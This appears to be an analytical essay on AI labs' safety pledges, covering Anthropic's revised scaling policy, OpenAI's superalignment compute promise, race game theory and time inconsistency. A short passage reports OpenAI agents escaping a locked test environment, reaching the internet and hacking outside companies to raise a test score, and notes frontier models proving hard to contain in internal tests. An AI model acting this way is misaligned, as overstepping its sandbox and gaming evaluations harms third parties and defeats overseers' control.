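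Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety procedures. It acknowledged that compliance might require technical breakthroughs, and expected the level 3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints".

In a footnote, Anthropic said that when it judged how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing danger. It wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, and wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It allowed an exception for rivals' conduct only in an extreme emergency.

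In October 2024 and again in May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But the 2024 version also contained the wider escape clause, which relied on an argument much like the one Anthropic had rejected in the 2023 footnote. Under the clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was already creating the danger, because its own model would add little to it. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

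Anthropic doesn't seem to have used the clause. It put its level 3 safeguards in place in May 2025 and later said it had done so at reasonable cost.

Anthropic gave three official reasons for the rewrite of February 2026:

- Nobody could tell for certain whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
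- Governments had not acted. Anthropic described an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which competitiveness came before safety.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

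Without competition from rivals, the difficulty of the safeguards wouldn't justify the repeal. The 2023 pledge already required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't meet a safety level. Pausing is a bad option only if rivals would use the time to get ahead. Anthropic made this argument in the policy itself, calling the situation a "collective action problem". Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, has made a broader case against rigid commitments.

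Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. That is reasonable if the forecast is good, but a lab can make such a forecast at any time, and outsiders can't easily check it.

Competition alone doesn't explain the timing of the rewrite either. Anthropic already had close rivals in 2023. By its own account, it had hoped that governments would help coordinate safeguards by the time models became much more dangerous. By early 2026, governments had done little and the thresholds were getting close. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its newest model couldn't yet automate the work of its junior AI researchers, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Anthropic dropped the pledge as its trigger approached, which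 fits time inconsistency at least as well as it fits pressure from rivals.

An appendix to the 2026 policy contains the two narrower promises to delay a highly capable model. One applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other applies when all its competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will also try to copy a rival's better safety measure if this costs no more than it cost the rival, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

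In the race model, safety is lowest when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. Neither promise to delay covers that situation. Both also require strong evidence about models that rivals may not have released. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a promise applies.

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic's models would add little to a danger others have created. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve the report on their own.

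Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added what it called a clarification, stating that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. The newest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. In it, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require a pause, but this is a statement of intent that no outsider could hold it to.

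Version 3.4 also narrows the definition of a highly capable model, on which both promises to delay depend. Such a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI automation must plausibly have helped to double the pace of AI progress. The definition isn't met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing down. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend might well stay steady. Some other changes have strengthened the policy. Since late April the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

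### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

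OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect. Anthropic could act once a rival was about to cross a threshold, whereas the trigger in OpenAI's announcement was a system that a rival had already released. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the rival, but if the least careful lab had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still keep that promise. Under both clauses, a lab's standard depended partly on the worst behavior in the industry.

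### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it is sure the other will, and defects only out of fear that the other won't.

The same rules can produce either game, depending on how dangerous it is to skip precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a two-player race in which a player who always skips precautions has a fixed chance of losing everything. The table gives lab A's average payoff when that chance is 30% and when it is 70%.

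| What the labs do | A's payoff at 30% risk | A's payoff at 70% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 59 | 59 |
| A is careless, B is careful | 85 | 36 |
| Both are careless | 48 | 20 |
| A is careful, B is careless | 5 | 5 |

At 30% risk, A does better by being careless whatever B does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two labs end up with 48 each instead of the 59 each they would get if both were careful. At 70%, A does best by matching B, which makes it an assurance game. The game changes from the first kind to the second at a risk of about 52%. Above about 92%, A does better by being careful even if B is careless.

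The remedy depends on whether labs face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Reassurance can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that knows its rival will hold back has even more to gain by racing. Someone, such as a government with the power to fine, has to punish labs that defect. In an assurance game, good evidence that the others are holding back is enough to keep a lab from racing.

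More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the petition fits an assurance game just as well. In an assurance game, each lab would slow down if it expected the others to, but as in a prisoner's dilemma, it would refuse to do so alone.

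The labs' own policies suggest an assurance game. Anthropic promises to match its competitors if all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and OpenAI's 2025 clause let it lower its safeguards only after someone else had behaved worse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

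A lab's statement that it would slow down if its rivals did is only modest evidence that it would. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down, so it has reason to say this even if it would not follow them. Its behavior after rivals had verifiably held back would be stronger evidence.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race in which two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, there's a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose profits grow at a rate $k$ when both firms race, and at $gk$ when both slow down to the speed of safety research. If racing brings a constant risk $\lambda$ of disaster per year, both firms are better off at the slower speed when

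$$\lambda > (1-g)k.$$

With $k$ at 10% a year and $g$ at one half, racing together is bad for both firms once the yearly risk is above about 5%, but they won't necessarily hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, the firms may end up either racing or holding back, as in an assurance game. At high risk, holding back is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about profits, so firms that also cared about harm to others would find restraint easier.

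In a model of a longer race, firms find restraint harder if they can hide their newest AI systems for a while, because one could secretly build a lead before its rival reacted. Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict this with their finding that information about rivals adds to the danger, but teams in their 2013 model choose only once. Those teams can use what they know about a rival to decide how much risk to take, but they can't respond to cheating later. In the longer race, fear of that response helps keep firms honest.

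### Slowing down alone in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down unilaterally this year. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, Axios, August 2026). After a research model then gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, November 2026).

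These pauses disprove the literal claim that no lab can slow down alone. But they were short, and OpenAI was responding to failures in its own security, which gave it a selfish reason to stop for a while, whatever its rivals were doing. The pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI could sustain a six-month stop over a danger that hadn't yet appeared.

Anthropic's delay comes closer to that case. In an essay published on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first big stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is about training, although Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the delay as a pause in general releases. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect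 the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Six weeks is a substantial delay in a race where, as Amodei put it, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the compute in a frontier training run grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks, and by 5% in the eleven days of OpenAI's autumn pause. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

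The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors didn't punish it. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought six weeks was too short to matter.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, but outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

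Anthropic made this decision nine months after it withdrew its general promise to pause, and it doesn't seem to have ever paused under the old pledge. A lab can evidently restrain itself without a pledge, but it also decides when the restraint ends. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

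Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the same post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop. He argued that if AI has, say, an 80% chance of going well when a careful lab builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, the careful lab makes the world more dangerous by dropping out. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but every lab can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them stops. Dearnaley also noted that OpenAI had slowed by a similar amount in the autumn and that Chinese labs seemed to be falling behind. If Anthropic took this into account, its delay was partly a response to less pressure from rivals, as one would expect in an assurance game.

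Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Withholding a model costs a lab sales that it needs to cover its large compute bills. But it doesn't necessarily slow the race, because the lab can still use the model to help build the next one. Rivals also can't see how far ahead the lab is, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain under that condition.

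Amodei wants laws that give outside evaluators the same access as employees and limit how fast labs can use AI to build better AI. He suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop its successor. Anthropic will first try a 14-day wait on its own.

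## Why a pledge is easier to make than to keep later

Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before it uses a much stronger model to build the next one requires nothing of the company until it has such a model. With most founding commitments, a lab likewise makes the promise early and bears the burden years later, if at all, and by then keeping the promise may no longer be its best plan. People often confuse three different reasons for this time inconsistency. A lab may give too much weight to whatever is immediate, its growth may have increased what it must give up to keep the promise, or it may already have received most of the promise's benefits.

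### Present bias

Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that someone who plans his spending generally won't stick to the plan later, even if his income and wants turn out just as he expected. The exception is someone who discounts the future at a constant rate, because he gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957, and so makes the same choice in both years. Strotz supposed that most people instead start out giving too much weight to the near future.

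The economist David Laibson illustrates present bias with a choice between massages in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010). The choice is first between 15 minutes now and 20 minutes in an hour, and then between the same two massages with both delayed by a week. Someone with present bias may take the shorter massage today but prefer the longer one next week, although the extra wait is an hour in both cases.

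A simple way to model this is to multiply everything that isn't immediate by a number $\beta$ below 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6, and a pledge will cost a lab 5 when it falls due and bring a benefit of 8 some time afterwards. From a distance, the lab multiplies both by 0.6 and compares a cost of 3 with a benefit of 4.8, so it makes the pledge. On the due date the cost is immediate and counts in full. The lab now compares 5 with 4.8 and breaks its word. In general, a lab will make a pledge and later break it if the cost $c$ and the benefit $b$ satisfy

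$$\beta b < c < b.$$

In this example, that covers any cost between 4.8 and 8. The lab keeps cheaper pledges, and it never makes more expensive ones.

A company can show present bias, giving too much weight to immediate rewards, if its managers have to show results every quarter. Economists already model other organizations this way. Halac and Yared, for instance, study a present-biased government that tends to overspend. Nobody seems to have measured present bias at an AI lab.

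Strotz thought a person who recognized this problem could either restrict their future choices, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, or make only plans they knew they would follow. A lab that understood its own present bias would therefore welcome a binding rule or promise less.

In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson also considers a weaker form of commitment, an asset whose owner must start selling it one period before receiving the money. A lab could copy this by giving a year's notice before it changes a pledge. When it decided whether to give notice, both the cost and the benefit of the change would still be in the future, so the lab in the example would compare 3 with 4.8 and leave the pledge alone.

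### Growing stakes

A lab with no present bias may also break a pledge because keeping it has become expensive. Suppose a lab has promised to delay its work for a month if a model fails a safety test, and the delay costs it a month's revenue. That is about $83 million for a lab with $1 billion of yearly revenue, and about $4.2 billion for one with $50 billion. If the lab's reputation for keeping its word is worth $500 million at either size, it will keep the promise only until its revenue reaches $6 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is more than ten times that.

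These figures probably overstate the cost, since a lab can keep selling its older models during a delay. The reputational benefit could also grow, because a bigger company has more customers and regulators to reassure. A pledge becomes harder to keep only if its cost grows faster than its benefit to the lab. The benefit to the public probably grows, because stronger models can do more harm, but the lab receives only part of it.

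A lab that foresaw its growth would know from the start that it would want to break the promise at $6 billion. If growing stakes are the whole explanation, the lab either misjudged its future or promised something it didn't expect to deliver. Misjudgment is plausible, since OpenAI expected to spend at least five times what Sutskever had once thought all the hardware for AGI would cost on computing power in 2026 alone.

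A notice period would help little here. The lab would simply give notice a year before it expected the pledge to become too expensive.

### Benefits collected in advance

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a problem that can arise even if the decision-maker is patient and costs never change. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not pay for dams there. People know that once enough houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents have a similar problem. Once an invention exists, everyone could use it more cheaply without a patent, but inventors would invent less if they expected the government to cancel patents.

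A lab's pledge resembles a patent in that other people act on it before it has to be honored. Suppose a pledge immediately brings the lab recruits, donations and trust worth 7. Keeping it later means giving up 5 and gaining 3 in goodwill, so making and keeping the pledge is worth 7 − 5 + 3 = 5. But by the time the pledge falls due, the lab already has the 7, and it keeps all of it by breaking the pledge, which leaves it 2 better off than keeping its word. If recruits and donors expect this, they stay away and the lab gets nothing, although a binding pledge would have earned it 5.

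Kydland and Prescott stressed that shortsightedness doesn't cause this problem, and that policymakers needn't be "stupid or evil" to fall into it. They take the whole future into account, but they can no longer influence decisions other people have already made.

Labs keep hiring, so breaking a promise can lose them next year's recruits. In the example, the lab will keep its pledge if breaking it would lose future trust worth more than 2. A lab is therefore most tempted to break its pledge when it has already received a one-off benefit, such as a founding team, and doesn't need the same people's trust again.

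As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott suggested simple rules, so that everyone would notice a violation, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in an emergency. Their example was Congress passing economic rules that took effect only after two years. A similar delay would help a lab keep its pledge because employees could leave and donors could stop giving before a change took effect, so the lab would still have something to lose.

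### OpenAI's promise of compute for superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to safety research on superalignment, its name for the problem of getting AI that is much smarter than people to follow human intentions (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI wanted to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so the plan depended on having enough chips.

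OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, inviting machine-learning experts to apply even if they had never worked on alignment. Leike, the superalignment team's co-leader, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined the team.

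The promise was vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not later purchases, and it had no yearly schedule. A source told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Kahn reports, citing about six people familiar with the team's work, that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its managers repeatedly refused requests for extra capacity between budget meetings. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that share and OpenAI's promise refer to the same total, the team got at most two-fifths of what it would have got at 5% a year.

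The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, later testified that she heard at the end of 2024 that the team would be disbanded (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Kahn's account is better evidence of the date because he published it within days of Leike's resignation.

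That summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman used similar words in a post (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024).

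The 2023 announcement supports only part of this interpretation. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, but it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If ordinary product safety counts toward the 20%, OpenAI may have been able to meet much of the promise with work it was already doing.

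The four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading, OpenAI can still keep its promise. Doing so would now be fairly cheap. If its compute spending has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2023, in line with its long-run average, a fifth of one year's spending at the 2023 level is less than 2% of this year's spending. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures showing how much it has delivered.

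Growing stakes are therefore a poor explanation for what happened. The promised amount was fixed while the company's supply of chips grew, although each chip may have become more valuable as demand for ChatGPT rose. Managers also refused the team's requests within months, which left little time for the stakes to grow.

Kydland and Prescott's problem fits better. OpenAI got the publicity and the recruits in the summer of 2023, and the cost came later, in successive quarterly budgets. By then the researchers had already joined, and the vague terms made it hard for them to prove that OpenAI was breaking its word. OpenAI did suffer some harm from its conduct, as at least six other safety researchers left around the same time as Leike and Sutskever, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders.

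Present bias could have produced the same refusals. A product team needs chips now, while alignment research may produce results only years later. A four-year promise without milestones lets managers put off giving researchers their share every time, which Strotz called the "mañana effect". OpenAI could have set a yearly quota in 2023 if it had recognized this temptation. It didn't, which is slight evidence against present bias, though a lab that didn't expect to be tempted would have seen no need for a quota.

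Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If so, loss of control was part of the cause. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. That fits Kydland and Prescott's account, but it also fits a promise that nobody had seriously planned to fund.

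### Karnofsky's case against binding commitments

Holden Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake for Anthropic to make its pause pledge so rigid. He spent about a year pushing to replace it and led the work on the February 2026 policy that did so. He had also helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, but says he never meant them to bring about a voluntary pause. He hoped they would make companies hurry to develop safeguards, give governments tested practices to turn into law, and build agreement about the risks.

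In his view, a rigid commitment makes the wrong decision harder to take later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well enough, but makes the right decision harder if they didn't. He thinks AI changes so fast that labs will often commit themselves to the wrong thing, and that he had underestimated how hard it is to write a good commitment.

Karnofsky draws his examples from Anthropic's work. To meet its level 3 security standard, the company focused on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model. One of its main measures was to limit how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

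He is more positive about Anthropic's work to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work required cooperation between many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. Even so, he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

Both of these targets were at least partly achievable. But the next level of safeguards seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the danger thresholds for that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be the same. The staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He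 compares this to running a 5K, where trying for a personal record produces a faster time than trying for a world record.

Rigid thresholds also put pressure on Anthropic's judgments about its models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its own policy would require a pause or slowdown, which Karnofsky expected to damage the company severely and benefit the public little. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he didn't want it to keep working under that pressure.

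Even an honest lab would respond to such incentives. Suppose missing a real danger would cost a lab 20, and declaring the danger would cost it $C$. The lab does better to declare when the probability of danger is above $C/20$. If declaring it means adding safeguards at a cost of 1, a probability of 5% is enough, but if it means a pause at a cost of 10, the lab will wait until the probability reaches 50%. Since a pause costs more as revenue grows, a growing lab may demand stronger evidence every year while its written threshold stays the same.

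Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals that its staff consider ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest because no finding automatically forces the company to stop. He thinks fear of public embarrassment and bad performance reviews will still push people to meet the goals, though he admits this may be weaker than the threat of having to stop training.

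Karnofsky had reason to emphasize the pressure because it supports the change he wanted, and his marriage to Daniela Amodei gives him a financial interest in Anthropic. But his account reflects poorly on the conditions under which the company assessed its earlier models, which makes it more credible than a general complaint about red tape.

### Commitment and flexibility

Strotz expected uncertainty to be the main reason people don't bind themselves more often, because they will give something up to keep their options open. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analyze the trade-off between binding oneself and keeping options open for a person who is tempted to spend too much now but will learn something relevant before deciding how much to save.

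The same trade-off applies to the lab with $\beta=0.6$ and a later benefit of 8. Suppose keeping its pledge is equally likely to cost 3, 5 or 10, and the lab doesn't know in advance which it will be. Looking ahead, it would like to keep the pledge at 3 or 5 and drop it at 10. If it is free to choose on the due date, it will keep the pledge only at 3, because 5 is more than the discounted benefit of $0.6 \times 8 = 4.8$. If the pledge is rigid, the lab must keep it even at 10. The table gives the average benefit minus cost, without the extra weight on the present, and shows what changes if the highest possible cost is 14.

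| Arrangement | Cost is 3, 5 or 10 | Cost is 3, 5 or 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab decides on the due date | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Rigid pledge | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Pledge with an exception for costs above 8, which outsiders can check | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The rigid pledge is better than freedom when the worst surprise is 10, and worse when it is 14. In effect, Karnofsky is arguing that the surprises in AI are large and that the people at Anthropic mostly want to reduce risk. Someone who thinks commercial temptation is strong and the main dangers are foreseeable should prefer the rigid pledge.

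The last row avoids the trade-off. Amador and colleagues point out that if outsiders could observe and verify the new information, a contract could account for it and remove the temptation. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different events. Anthropic's 2023 safety levels were a rule of this kind, but the company's tests couldn't determine whether a model had reached the next level.

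Amador and colleagues find that when only the decision maker knows how urgent the need to spend is, the best arrangement includes a minimum level of savings. Under certain conditions, this minimum is the only restriction needed, and the person can choose freely above it. Without the minimum, people who claim the most urgent need would spend more than any real need could justify, so there is no reason to give them a choice.

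A lab could commit a fixed minimum share of its compute to safety research each year and remain free to spend more. OpenAI's 20% promise might have worked this way if it had included a yearly amount. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets a minimum for disclosure by requiring the company to publish its reports and roadmap. Karnofsky concedes that the policy doesn't require these documents to be good, but he expects outsiders to compare them with other companies' and shame the companies that do badly.

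In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the original paper's results. They showed that the best arrangement can sometimes include "money burning", or deliberately wasting resources, because it can discourage people from claiming an exception they don't need. A lab could do something similar by agreeing to pay a large penalty whenever it departed from a pledge. It could still respond to a real surprise, but the penalty would discourage it from using a weak excuse.

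### Leaving the decision with the lab

A flexible policy returns the decision to the people whom the pledge was supposed to restrain. Karnofsky's own account is some of the best evidence for this objection. If the cost of a pause put pressure on Anthropic's staff when they judged whether a model was dangerous, it will also put pressure on its leaders when they decide whether to pause. The new policy may well produce more honest risk reports, but a report that a model is dangerous doesn't oblige the leaders to pause.

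Some critics added that people had relied on the pause pledge when making career decisions. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. If the critics are right, the pledge had already helped Anthropic recruit people before the company withdrew it, as in Kydland and Prescott's problem.

Karnofsky, who helped design the pledges, doubts that a rigid one would have made any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. He predicts a problem of time inconsistency, in which a company that made the promise only to look good would abandon it as soon as it became burdensome. If he is right, the repeal did little to reduce safety. But the same reasoning applies to the goals in the new roadmap, which Anthropic can also revise. Anthropic's six-week training delay in late 2026 doesn't refute him, since its policy did not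 require the delay.

He also rejects the idea that the company can change its policy whenever it likes, because this revision took a long and difficult year. That difficulty was real, but it came from inside the company. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would have begun with a public decision, giving outsiders time to react before the change took effect.

He can imagine circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but they depend on the politics of the moment and how convincing the evidence is. He has very little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

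Another way to relieve the pressure on staff is to keep the automatic consequence but let outsiders judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky supports outside review but calls it experimental and high-stakes. A reviewer would see sensitive information and could criticize Anthropic publicly, and the company could hardly defend itself without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and may become major donors to them. These problems call for care in choosing a reviewer, but they only weakly support leaving the judgment with Anthropic's employees, who have a more direct conflict of interest because many of them own shares in the company.

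## Changed beliefs and rationalization

Karnofsky defended the end of the pause pledge partly by admitting he had underestimated how hard it is to write a good commitment. If labs generally drop pledges because they have learned something, their record looks much better.

A promise is usually a means to an end, and new facts can mean that keeping it no longer serves that end. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates points out that nobody should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. OpenAI could make a similar argument about openness. In 2015 its founders feared that one company would control powerful AI. Musk thought the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. This defense works if many well-meaning users can hold a few bad ones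 in check. But if a model can teach anyone to make a dangerous virus, one bad user is enough to cause serious harm, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing such a model to keep a promise of openness would increase the risk of misuse that openness was meant to reduce.

The founders also had little evidence to guide their promises. The most impressive AI systems of 2015 labeled photographs and played Atari games, and OpenAI's leaders had not yet revised their estimate of how much compute they would need. It would be surprising if all of those promises still looked wise.

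But a new belief justifies only the changes it requires. A lab that decides its models are too dangerous to give away has a reason to keep them on its own servers, but that belief alone is no reason to hide how large they are.

### OpenAI's retreat from openness

In its 2015 founding statement, OpenAI encouraged researchers to publish but did not promise to publish everything, so it promised less than its name suggests.

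On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the announcement, Sutskever emailed his co-founders about an article that criticized the plan. According to the article, open research would help whoever was least careful if a safe AI turned out to be harder to build than an unsafe one. Sutskever wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied, "Yup".

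OpenAI quoted this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed. The quotation in the main text of its post stops just before Sutskever's next remark, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI printed the full email in a note.

OpenAI then became less open in stages. It held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it published the size and design of GPT-3 but sold access to the model instead of giving it away. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 included test scores but left out the model's size, design, training data and training compute. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving these out. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet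 as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much. That overstates how much his own view had changed, since he had expected from the start that the sharing would end.

On January 31, 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights. "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here," he answered, as quoted by Willison (2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority. Fortune's headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), makes this sound more like a company position than it was.

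That August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models since GPT-2 with weights that anyone could download and modify. It kept the training data private. Two days later it launched a stronger model, GPT-5, without releasing the weights.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published AI principles that listed four "AI applications we will not pursue": technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything that goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Pichai said Google would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and veterans'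 healthcare.

Google removed the passage in February 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Hassabis and Manyika cited more than global competition in Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that accompanied the change. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones, and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published frameworks companies could follow. They also argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

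The last of these reasons could justify dropping a ban on weapons, but the others are weaker. The 2018 entry on weapons covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, so Google could have kept it while selling a general-purpose model for ordinary uses. A general framework for managing AI risks doesn't settle whether a company should build weapons. Hassabis and Manyika never mention weapons in the post, or any argument for keeping the old list.

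### How people come to believe what suits them

Hassabis and Sutskever may have been entirely sincere, but sincere people can still rationalize, which means adopting a reason because it supports what they already want to do. People often do this without noticing.

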